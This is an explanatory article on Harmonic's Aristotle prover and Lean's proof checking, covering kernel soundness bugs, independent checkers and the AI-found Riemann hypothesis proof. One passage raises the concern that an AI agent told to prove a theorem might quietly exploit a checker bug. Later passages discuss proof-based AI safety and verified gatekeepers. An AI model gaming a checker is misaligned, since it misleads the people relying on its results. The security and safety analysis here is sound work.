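# Tudor Achim on formally verified mathematical reasoning as trustworthy AI

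## Tudor Achim, Harmonic and the Lean proof checker

Tudor Achim is co-founder and chief executive of Harmonic, an AI company in Palo Alto, California. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Language models are prone to hallucinations, false statements that they present as true. Achim argues that Lean's check makes AI reasoning trustworthy even when the model makes many mistakes. The strength of his argument depends on what the check consists of and how often it has failed.

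Achim holds a bachelor's degree in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University and was a PhD candidate in the same subject at Stanford. He co-founded Helm.ai, which makes software for self-driving cars, and was its chief technology officer. These details come from *The future of formal mathematics is here* (2025), a notice from SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, for a talk he gave there.

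### The founding of Harmonic

Achim founded Harmonic in 2023 with Vlad Tenev, who is its executive chairman and also the chief executive of the stock-trading company Robinhood. Tenev studied mathematics at Stanford and left a doctoral program at UCLA after a year.

Achim was talking with a friend about training AI to prove theorems as early as 2015. In a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…*, he recalled that nobody then had a good system for choosing the next step of a proof from an infinite range of possibilities. A Go program, by comparison, picks from a limited number of points on a board. Language models removed that obstacle. Over the same decade, Lean became good enough for mathematicians to build a large library in it, and Lean 4 was officially released in September 2023. In a later podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's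 *Mathematical Superintelligence*, Tenev places these developments closer together. He says Lean 3 was "essentially beta software", Lean 4 matured in about the month Harmonic launched, and OpenAI's GPT-4 came out around the same time.

The founders call their goal "mathematical superintelligence". Tenev defines it as the combination of AI with formal verification, meaning proof that a computer can check. In a 2025 press release, Harmonic went further and promised problem-solving "at a level far exceeding human capabilities", with guaranteed accuracy and no hallucinations. Tenev's definition describes a method, which does not by itself imply superhuman ability or justify the blanket guarantee.

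Harmonic raised $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 at a valuation of nearly $900 million, and $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion. The last figure comes from *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Harmonic charges for Aristotle by usage, so Achim has a commercial interest in persuading people that machine-checked output deserves more trust than other AI output. The company has also given $300,000 to the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, according to Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. Outsiders can at least test Achim and Tenev's claims about Lean for themselves.

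### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist now at Amazon Web Services, created Lean to verify software, and mathematicians later adopted it in numbers few people expected. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Achim explains that Lean treats a theorem as a function whose inputs are the assumptions and whose output is the conclusion. If someone writes a program that turns the inputs into the output, and it compiles, they have shown that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

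His simplest example has three statements. Suppose that A is true, that A implies B, and that B implies C. Then C is true. In Lean:

```
theorem t (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (h1 : A → B) (h2 : B → C) : C := h2 (h1 a)
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. `Prop` marks A, B and C as statements, `a` is a proof of A, `h1` is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and `h2` turns any proof of B into a proof of C. The proof, which comes after `:=`, applies `h1` to `a` to get a proof of B, then applies `h2` to that result to get a proof of C. Lean accepts the proof because each input has the type its function requires and the final output has the type given in the theorem statement.

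Swapping the two functions gives `h1 (h2 a)`, which Lean rejects because `h2` takes a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A. If A is "n is divisible by 4", B is "n is even" and C is "n² is even", a human reader would happily go straight from A to C, since the missing step is obvious. Lean does not accept a step just because it looks obvious, so the author has to supply B.

Achim compares this to chess. The theorem is a claim that one position can lead to another, the proof is the list of moves, and Lean checks each move against the rule book. Lean's kernel, a small core program, does this checking and accepts or rejects each step. Most people write proofs using tactics, commands that carry out one or more steps, rather than as bare functions. For the theorem above, they might type `apply h2`, `apply h1`, `exact a`, working backwards from C. The tactics assemble the same expression, `h2 (h1 a)`,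 and the kernel checks it. If a faulty tactic or a hallucinating AI model produces a bad expression, the kernel rejects it. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, an interview with Lorica (2026), de Moura said that Lean is a big piece of code, but a user who wants to rely on a proof has to trust only the kernel.

Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, the shared and open library of mathematics already proved in Lean, has about 2.5 million lines, and Tenev compares using one of its theorems to calling a function from a software library. When the podcast host Nathan Labenz asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it cited the Mathlib theorem that states this.

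A user can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, to outline a long argument and fill in the parts later. Lean will compile the file with a warning. Internally, `sorry` works as an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, that can be used to prove anything, so a theorem that depends on it remains incomplete.

### The three axioms

Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms in addition to Lean's built-in rules. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so either can replace the other in a proof. `Quot.sound` makes items equal when they are grouped together, as 1:00 and 13:00 are on a clock face. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any collection proved to be non-empty.

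In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Achim says the axiom of choice is "not saying anything controversial", which slightly understates the disagreement about it. Choosing an element from one non-empty set is uncontroversial, but Lean's axiom chooses an element from every non-empty collection at once and gives no rule for the choice. Together with Lean's other principles, it also implies that every statement is either true or false, a law that constructive mathematicians do not accept. The great majority of mathematicians accept both the axiom and this law.

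Logicians had already shown that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if a certain set theory is. That theory consists of ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics, plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) strengthened this result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proving that Lean and this set theory prove exactly the same formulas about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A user of Lean therefore has to trust somewhat more than the usual axioms, but set theorists would not find the extra assumption alarming.

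### What acceptance establishes

If Lean accepts a theorem, and neither its proof nor anything the proof depends on uses `sorry` or any axiom beyond the three standard ones, then the formal statement follows from those axioms and the definitions it uses. This holds provided that the axioms are consistent and the kernel applied its rules correctly. The assumptions inside the statement need not be true. A theorem that assumes A holds even if A is false, because it states only what would follow from A. Lean also cannot establish that a formal statement means what its author intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains this limit.

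The same manual page distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, written to trick the user or exploit a bug. It classifies all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and recommends the strictest of four checks for malicious proofs.

| Check | What it catches | What the user still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Gaps or `sorry` in the theorem itself, honest bugs in tactics | The imported files are complete and their axioms sound |
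| `#print axioms` | `sorry` or extra axioms anywhere beneath the theorem | The authors of imported files are honest |
| `lean4checker` | Code that slips a theorem past the kernel | Nobody has corrupted the stored files or altered how the statement reads |
| `comparator` | Tampering with the statement or with the user's computer | Lean's logic, the kernel, `comparator` and its sandbox, and the wording of the trusted statement |

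With `comparator`, a person writes the formal statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox so that hostile code can do no damage. It then exports the proof, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement.

### Kernel bugs and independent checkers

The kernel is software too, and a single bug in it can allow a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which every other statement can be proved. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), a developer at the Lean FRO, writes that for years people found very few such bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them.

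On July 22 the Lean developers fixed a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* explains, and `comparator` already guarded against such programs.

A more serious case followed within days. The Collatz conjecture holds that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" with no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, and the Lean team published a fix within an hour of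 that report.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug. Some data types contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one. If none of the definition's parts used a parameter, the translation dropped the parameter and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Kumar's proof put an ill-formed expression there. The part of Lean that processes ordinary typed code would have caught it, but a program can bypass that part and pass definitions directly to the kernel. Nanoda did check the expression, but the expression also exploited a separate bug in Nanoda, which had already been fixed in the newest version. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that `comparator` gave no protection either.

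In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) criticized Lean's practice of storing whole proofs as data. Lean does this partly so that other programs can recheck the proofs, but it takes a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down along with the first.

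De Moura replies that fooling both checkers took two unrelated bugs, and events since then mostly support him. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to search the kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. At least one would have got past `comparator` when it ran only the official kernel, according to the list of fixes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*. Paulson's observation still holds in a narrow sense, since a bug hunter found these errors before any checker flagged them. But a second checker would have rejected proofs that exploited them, which matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a proof.

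Another failure, in September, occurred outside the kernel. Lean lets authors run a long calculation in fast compiled code and accept the answer as an additional axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-slicing function that, given an extremely large position, returned an empty string by its logical definition but the whole original string when compiled. The security firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks beside them. Running `#print axioms` would have shown a fourth axiom in the list.

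The Lean developers' longer-term answer is a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. In October, de Moura (2026) announced Lean 4.35 in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. This version has a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of these, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. It has a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming that the underlying set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, which is somewhat circular, but this could let a false theorem through only if con-leche had a flaw and a flaw in the official kernel had also caused it to accept con-leche's consistency proof. A translation of con-leche into the language Rust, called con-ron, guards against errors in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program.

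A third member of the set, lean4lean, shows why independence matters. Mario Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* that the effort to verify lean4lean had already exposed one soundness bug in Lean. Yet lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for that part of the logic copied the official design.

By November 2026 the public test site Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 of the site's invalid proofs, while con-leche rejected 94 and gave no verdict on the other three. These tests protect against known mistakes but cannot rule out new ones. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked, though some fear that an agent told to prove a hard theorem might quietly do so instead. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared that month, con-leche was among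 the tools people used to check it.

Size may be the harder problem to solve. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is over 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an attempt to compile it ran out of memory, and that compiling succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another project exceeds 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura concedes that the current method of rechecking with outside kernels does not scale that far.

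## Achim's argument that machine-checked proofs make AI reasoning trustworthy

A proof can take years to find, but checking it in Lean is a mechanical job. Achim's case for trusting AI depends on this difference. Across his interviews, the argument is roughly this:

1. Mathematics is reasoning in small steps that other people can check.
2. Lean can express those steps, and its kernel rejects any that do not follow.
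3. A model can propose anything, but the user receives only proofs that the kernel has accepted.
4. The user can therefore rely on the result without trusting the model.

Wolfgang Ahrendt, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, shares Harmonic's aim. He wants AI to help write programs that people can trust without having to trust the AI.

Achim credits the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who in the late 1600s imagined a language for deduction, an automatic procedure for reasoning in it, and an encyclopedia of results to build on. Achim told Sequoia Capital that this more or less exists now. Lean is the language, Mathlib is the encyclopedia, and AI does the deducing. He returned to Leibniz in a 2026 TED talk, *The path to mathematical superintelligence*, which TED advertised as describing a framework "where errors are simply impossible". The kernel bugs of that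 summer show that this claim is too strong.

The argument also applies to proofs written by people. Achim said on Cognitive Revolution that mathematicians have long relied on their social networks to know who tends not to make mistakes, whereas anyone can contribute a proof to a Lean project and the computer will check it. Tenev thinks this makes peer review unnecessary for establishing that a proof is correct, if the kernel has no bugs and the author has set up the statement properly. Reviewers also judge whether a result is worth reading, which Lean cannot do. Achim suggests judging this by counting how many other projects build on the result.

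### How far the argument reaches

The first premise uses "mathematics" broadly, to mean any explanation that is consistent, follows from other facts and can survive a colleague's check. For Achim, this includes physics and even filing taxes. Labenz objected that almost no other field has the same kind of verification. Achim then narrowed the scope to problems where people agree on what counts as a valid sequence of reasoning steps, or "anything that's quantitative and logical in nature". That includes software, but he doubts it includes history essays, and he and Tenev have disagreed about this since at least 2024.

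To test Aristotle's limits, Labenz asked it to prove that "all is love". It declined on the grounds that the statement was philosophical. Tenev thought the first version of Aristotle would have built a theory around the phrase and produced a correct proof. This is quite possible, because whoever picks the definitions and axioms can make almost any conclusion follow from them. Such a proof would be valid but would establish nothing about love. Tenev also imagined a future system that turns news reports into axioms and draws conclusions from them, but those conclusions would be no more reliable than the reports.

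Labenz also wondered whether a system trained on formal reasoning could ever have an idea as new as Einstein's. Achim replied that Einstein overturned common sense about space and time but still wrote his theory in the existing language of differential geometry. He added that Lean can encode any theory one person can explain to another. This is a good answer to the worry that Lean could not express a new theory, but it does not address whether a model trained on Lean would think of one.

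Achim predicts that in 2030 "we will have theoretical explanations for everything, basically". He expects perhaps five self-consistent theories that unify quantum mechanics with general relativity, and says physicists will have to build new colliders to find out which is right. He added that "AI is not omniscient", so he accepts that proof alone cannot settle facts about the physical world. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, moments earlier, that the system will be able to "explain anything correctly", since at least four of the five theories would be wrong.

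### What the hallucination guarantee covers

In July 2025 Achim told TechCrunch that in the quantitative domains Aristotle supports, "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations" (quoted in The Decoder, *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, 2025). On Cognitive Revolution in 2026, he called hallucinations "a key part of a reasoning system" and said it doesn't make much sense to try to build language models without them.

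The two statements are consistent because the guarantee covers what Aristotle delivers, while the later remark is about the model inside it. A model that only repeated safe steps would never reach a proof that nobody had written before. Aristotle makes many mistakes while it searches, and the kernel rejects them before the user sees a result. Achim is also using "hallucination" loosely, since a guess that Lean rejects is never presented to anyone as a claim. The AI Report, a newsletter that interviewed him in 2026, paraphrased his view as saying that the real problem is the inability to verify hallucinations, and that AI should never grade its own homework.

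The guarantee is still limited to the formal proof. Aristotle's output includes many English comments explaining the proof, but Lean ignores comments, so a false explanation can accompany a valid proof. Aristotle can also translate a user's English question into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful. Harmonic promises on its product page, *Aristotle*, that a result "never rests on the AI being right". But the same page explains that if a user describes a property in plain English, the AI writes the theorem, so the result then depends on the AI being right about what the user meant.

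A guarantee against wrong answers also does not ensure that there will be an answer. Harmonic marks properties that Aristotle could not settle as "unresolved", which is honest and more useful than a confident guess. A Reuters story carried by KSL in October 2026 described the company's aim as "reducing" hallucinations and factual errors, an aim that is easier to defend than the 2025 version.

### A proof too long to read

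In 2023, AI models did high-school mathematics poorly, a year after doing elementary-school mathematics poorly. Harmonic began with its founders' thought experiment about what would happen if, ten years later, someone told a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Achim answered that the model would produce 100,000 pages that "you might as well throw in the trash", because they would probably contain a mistake and nobody could take them all in. Harmonic bet that writing the proof in Lean would solve both problems.

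Three years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the real proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, specifies where the zeros of a certain function lie, and it limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean with no comments. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he decided not to publish it.

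A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their statement gives four grounds:

- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
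- Several kernels, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nanoda checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

This is very strong confirmation of Achim's central claim. Within a day, mathematicians accepted a proof that none of them had read, without having to trust the model that produced it. But the case was favorable because the problem is famous, its statement is short, and specialists had written that statement in Lean before the proof existed. Most people who want something checked will not have those advantages.

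The episode is less favorable to Harmonic's business. Claude is a general-purpose model from a much larger company. In September OpenAI had solved another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and it too released a Lean proof. Tenev had guessed in 2024 that Navier–Stokes might be solved in 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2029. He was right about the first and too cautious about the second, but neither result came from Harmonic. Achim said early in 2026 that the debate between formal and informal mathematics was over and that formal mathematics had won. His rivals now seem to agree, at least about their most important results. But if the trust comes from Lean, customers can get it with any company's model, and Harmonic has to give them another reason to choose Aristotle.

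### Certainty and understanding

Achim's thought experiment also imagined people being unable to understand the proof. He maintains that formal output makes mathematics "digestible for humans" and that there is "no more interpretable way to output math than in Lean". A reader who does not understand a term can click through to its definition, then to the definitions behind that one, and so on to the most basic definitions.

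The Riemann proof, which contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, is hard to reconcile with this. Readers can click through them to see why each step is valid, but they get little idea of which few hundred matter. Maier reports that, as of November 22, nobody could explain the whole proof, including Alpöge, who says he has not mastered large parts of it.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede had described the problem in September, in response to the Navier–Stokes result. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp and use elsewhere. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first having some of the ideas that made it work. AI can now supply the logical proof alone, which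 De Toffoli and Duede conclude gives mathematicians an answer but not a solution. They also acknowledge that an insightful argument with gaps can hold a field back, and that formal checking helps with this.

Following the mathematician William Thurston, Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, uses "digestion" to mean mathematicians absorbing a proof and finding new uses for it. Achim uses almost the same word to mean something different. Guillen thinks this understanding is the purpose of mathematics. Guillen does not object to AI as such, and argues that mathematicians should take communal pride in a language model's new idea because the model draws on what they have built.

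De Toffoli and Duede go too far in refusing to call a certified answer a solution. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them whether or not anyone understands why it is true. But De Toffoli, Duede and Guillen have the stronger argument about digestibility. Lean makes a proof easy to inspect, but a person can inspect one for a long time without understanding it.

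Later work suggests a more modest claim that Achim could defend, which is that machine checking makes long proofs safer to simplify. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and another, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the shorter edition with six kernels in five hours, and all of them accepted it. Simplifying a long proof on paper always risks breaking it, but in Lean people can cut freely because the kernel rejects the proof if they cut too much.

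Someone still has to explain the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, but the guide is a draft and relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on November 25 that the proof still had neither a complete human explanation nor recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes. In 2024 Achim listed interpreting results among the future tasks of mathematicians, and he now expects them to stop checking proofs and become "tastemakers" who choose problems and judge techniques.

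### Trusting a proof and trusting a model

Interpretability researchers study the internals of AI models to work out how they produce their outputs. Achim thinks interpretability often serves as a stand-in for trustworthiness, because people want to know that a system does the right thing and follows the user's intent. He says Harmonic has "solved the trustworthiness question upfront" by having its system, Aristotle, write in Lean. He is curious about how Aristotle does mathematics, but is happy to leave that for later.

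Achim's argument is reasonable for a system that only writes proofs. An accepted proof of the right statement would hold even if the model were trying to deceive the user, as long as the model could not tamper with the checker.

Achim's own account of why people study interpretability includes the user's intent, but a checked proof contains no information about what a model aims at. The same model could prove a thousand theorems correctly and then, given access to a company's email, do something its owners would hate, which nobody could have predicted from the theorems. Checking a proof in Lean shows whether to trust that particular result, while researchers who worry about AI agents are mostly asking how the agents will behave.

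When Labenz asked the founders whether they worried about safety, Tenev answered. He said they were not so worried for now because Aristotle's outputs are constrained. It produces Lean files and does not send requests to anyone's Gmail account. He expects the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, and said Harmonic would have to take safety "much more seriously" once it connected the model to the outside world. He also thinks Harmonic is behind the "danger frontier" and can learn from other companies' mistakes.

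It is a sensible answer, but it won't hold for long. Since October 2026 Aristotle has worked on C programs and chip designs. An engineer at the DIII-D fusion facility says that it reproduced an algorithm from their plasma control system and generated a version for hardware. People still decide whether to run what it writes, so it is far from an autonomous agent. But Tenev's condition was that the outputs were just Lean files, and that is no longer true. In the same interview, Tenev said he would like Aristotle to power a spacecraft one day, like a benevolent version of the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. "A safe HAL 9000 sounds great," Achim said. Achim does not give a view on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation in either of his two long interviews, in 2024 and 2026.

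### Proof-based AI safety

Some researchers hope to extend the argument from what a model writes to what it does. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* describes a proposal by Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher, and Steve Omohundro, who founded the startup Beneficial AI Research, to use mathematical proof to keep advanced AI under control. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark makes nearly the same argument as Achim. A powerful AI writes the code along with a proof that the code is safe. Both may be far too long to read, but a person needs only a small proof checker, which Tegmark says could be 300 lines of Python.

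David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a general version of this argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification within that model. Only the verifier resembles what Harmonic has built. In mathematics, the other two parts take almost no extra work, because the axioms serve as the model of the world and the theorem serves as the specification.

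Critics have concentrated on the limits of formal verification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs work on systems with fully specified rules, which biology, chemistry and even physics do not provide. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says that one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The talk favors using AI to produce formally verified software, which is Harmonic's business, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

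Omohundro replied to Dickson by citing the rapid progress of AI theorem provers, and named Harmonic as an example. He wrote that several experts expected such systems to reach the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about provers has been comfortably met. This progress does not answer Dickson, though, because a better prover finds proofs faster from the premises people give it but cannot correct a poor model of the world.

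A narrower version of the idea is easier to defend. Its supporters suggest putting a formally verified gatekeeper between an AI and the equipment it controls, to block any action that breaks a few coarse but precise rules. Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services makes a similar argument in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026). He asks whether people would trust an AI agent to move money in and out of their bank accounts, and says that only a combination of neural networks and formal reasoning can provide that trust. Lean can check a proof that the agent can never transfer more than $500 a day, because that is a property of software. Proving that every transfer is in the customer's interest would first require someone to define that interest.

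## How Aristotle finds a proof, and its result on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problems

Lean checks proofs, but Aristotle has to find them. In October 2025 Harmonic published a technical report on how Aristotle did this at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six problems for the world's best high-school mathematicians. The version used there had a search program that builds Lean proofs step by step, a language model that drafts proofs in English and breaks them into lemmas, and a separate solver for geometry.

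### Searching step by step

The search starts from a Lean file that contains one or more `sorry` placeholders and tries to replace each with a proof. Each proof state consists of goals, which are statements still to prove, and the facts available for proving them. A language model takes the state and the steps so far as input and generates a piece of Lean code containing one or more tactics. Lean runs the code and returns either an error or the goals that remain. The model also scores how promising each resulting state looks.

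Harmonic illustrates the search with one direction of a basic law of logic, the distributivity of AND over OR. If P is true, and at least one of Q and R is true, then either P and Q are both true or P and R are. A Lean proof might look like this:

```
theorem distrib_and_or (P Q R : Prop) (h : P ∧ (Q ∨ R)) :
    (P ∧ Q) ∨ (P ∧ R) := by
  cases h with
  | intro p qr =>
    cases qr with
    | inl q => exact Or.inl ⟨p, q⟩
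    | inr r => exact Or.inr ⟨p, r⟩
```

The first `cases` splits the assumption into a proof of P and a proof of "Q or R", which leaves one goal. The second `cases` leaves two goals, one where Q is known and one where R is known. The two `exact` lines close these goals and complete the proof.

Aristotle proves a goal as soon as it finds one action that works. An action works only if Aristotle can prove every goal it creates, so the second `cases` would be useless if Aristotle could prove the Q branch but not the R branch. Similarly, a chess player needs only one good move, but it has to work against every possible reply.

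Since the model can propose an endless variety of actions, the program has to decide which deserve more time. Aristotle uses a variant of PUCT, a rule familiar from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. The standard rule gives each action this score:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Here Q is the action's average result so far (not the statement Q above), and P is how good the model thought the action was before trying it. "Visits" counts the tries of this action and "total visits" the tries of all actions from the same state. The constant c sets how strongly the program favors actions it has neglected. With invented numbers, c = 1 and 16 visits in all, the rule works out as follows:

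| Action | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 11 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 4/12 = 0.57 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.3 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.70 |

The program tries B, even though A has done better so far, because the model rated B highly and the program has hardly explored it. If four more tries leave B's average at 0.3, its score drops just below A's and the search goes back to A.

Harmonic's variant estimates P by sampling the model repeatedly and counting how often each action appears. It does not use the probability that the model assigns to an action's text, because people can write the same step in several ways, and each version would get only part of the step's probability. Aristotle also merges states that differ only superficially, so it does not solve the same goal twice.

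When an action creates several goals, Aristotle works on the hardest one first. The action fails if any goal can't be proved, so time spent on the easy ones could be wasted. But goals that share an undecided value have to be handled together. If the task is to find a number that is both even and prime, a program that treated the two conditions as separate goals could pick 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

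Aristotle can also try to prove that a goal is false. If it succeeds, it abandons that branch of the search. When the false goal is the user's theorem, Aristotle can return a disproof.

### Drafting lemmas in English

The search can solve many hard problems by itself, but it does better when someone has already broken a long proof into pieces. Aristotle does this with a series of requests to a language model:

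1. Write an informal proof of the theorem.
2. Rewrite it as a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. Translate the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Correct the translations using Lean's error messages.

The search then tries to prove the lemmas and use them to prove the theorem. If the theorem is still unproved, Aristotle marks the lemmas that were proved, keeps them, and prompts the model for new ones. The prompt also asks the model to consider whether the strategy is wrong, or is right but has steps too large for the search.

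Achim told Cognitive Revolution in February 2026 that the informal part makes "enormous quantities of mistakes" and that people shouldn't think of it as a very smart person planning the proof. He sees it partly as a way to manage context, since the search can work on a small step without keeping the whole plan in context. If Aristotle mistranslates a lemma, it may spend hours proving something useless, but the final proof must still prove the original formal statement.

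### Training before and during the attempt

Harmonic started with a pretrained language model and trained it by reinforcement learning. Aristotle searched for proofs of a large collection of statements, learned from the proofs it found, and searched again with the improved model. The collection was too large to translate into Lean by hand, so Harmonic built an AI system to do it.

Harmonic drew several kinds of training data from successful searches. It filtered out trivial proofs and trained the model to propose the steps in the rest. To improve the model's scoring, the company trained it on states that had led to a proof, alongside nearby states that had been found false or remained unproved after a long effort. It also treated intermediate goals as separate theorems, which turned a single long proof into many shorter examples.

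The model reasons in English before choosing an action. It also writes comments in the Lean code, which it can reread later in the proof. Harmonic had to force it to write comments early in training, but it later kept doing so under reinforcement learning alone. The company takes this as evidence that informal reasoning helps the formal search.

According to Achim, Harmonic tries to minimize the computation needed for future proofs. Brute force is often the way to prove an easy theorem with the least computation, but a model that relies on it will not learn what it needs for harder ones. He says the company has never used panels of mathematicians to compare proofs for elegance.

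On the hardest problems, Aristotle tries to prove the theorem and its lemmas, and if the theorem remains unproved, it retrains on those attempts and tries again. Harmonic says that before the IMO, this method solved problems the original model had failed to solve with the same search budget, though it gives no figures for the gain. The method is especially useful for unfamiliar definitions, because the model can learn from its first clumsy attempts to work with them.

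### Geometry outside Lean

Aristotle handles plane geometry with a solver built on a program called Yuclid. Yuclid finds which rules, such as those about similar triangles or midpoints, fit a numerical version of the diagram, then deduces what it can from those rules and from equations between lengths, ratios and angles. Achim calls this kind of system "really a grinder" because it tries every possible conclusion with little pattern recognition. On a standard set of 30 Olympiad problems, with the diagrams prepared in advance, Yuclid solved 17 and ran out of deductions on the rest in about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core.

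The wider method follows Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model suggests extra points or lines when the solver can deduce nothing more. The solver works outside Lean, so Lean's kernel does not check its deductions. However, Harmonic's published solutions include a Lean statement and proof for Problem 2, the one geometry problem Aristotle solved at the IMO.

### Five of six problems

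Aristotle solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. Human contestants with five perfect solutions earned gold medals in 2025, so Harmonic describes the result as equivalent to gold.

People translated the six problem statements into Lean by hand. Aristotle did the rest of the formalization, including all the lemmas. Some problems ask for an unknown value as well as a proof, such as the constant 4 in Problem 3. For these, a language model with mathematical programming tools first proposed candidate answers. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel, repeated the cycle of feedback and revision, and retrained during the attempt. The technical report does not give the running time or the cost. Contestants get nine hours over two days, so Aristotle can be compared with a human medalist only on the answers, not on the conditions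 under which they were produced.

Some of the proofs were unusual. The natural solution to Problem 1, about lines through a triangular grid of points, uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This fact is obvious from a drawing but tedious to justify in Lean. Aristotle found a more algebraic proof that used derangements, which are rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place.

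OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level that summer, with proofs in English that human judges marked. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, and DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think tuned for mathematics. Harmonic also credits ByteDance's Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score in Lean. But ByteDance reports that Seed-Prover completed four solutions and part of a fifth within the contest period, a silver-medal score, and finished the fifth afterwards. Tenev named only Harmonic, OpenAI and DeepMind when he listed the gold-level labs in February 2026.

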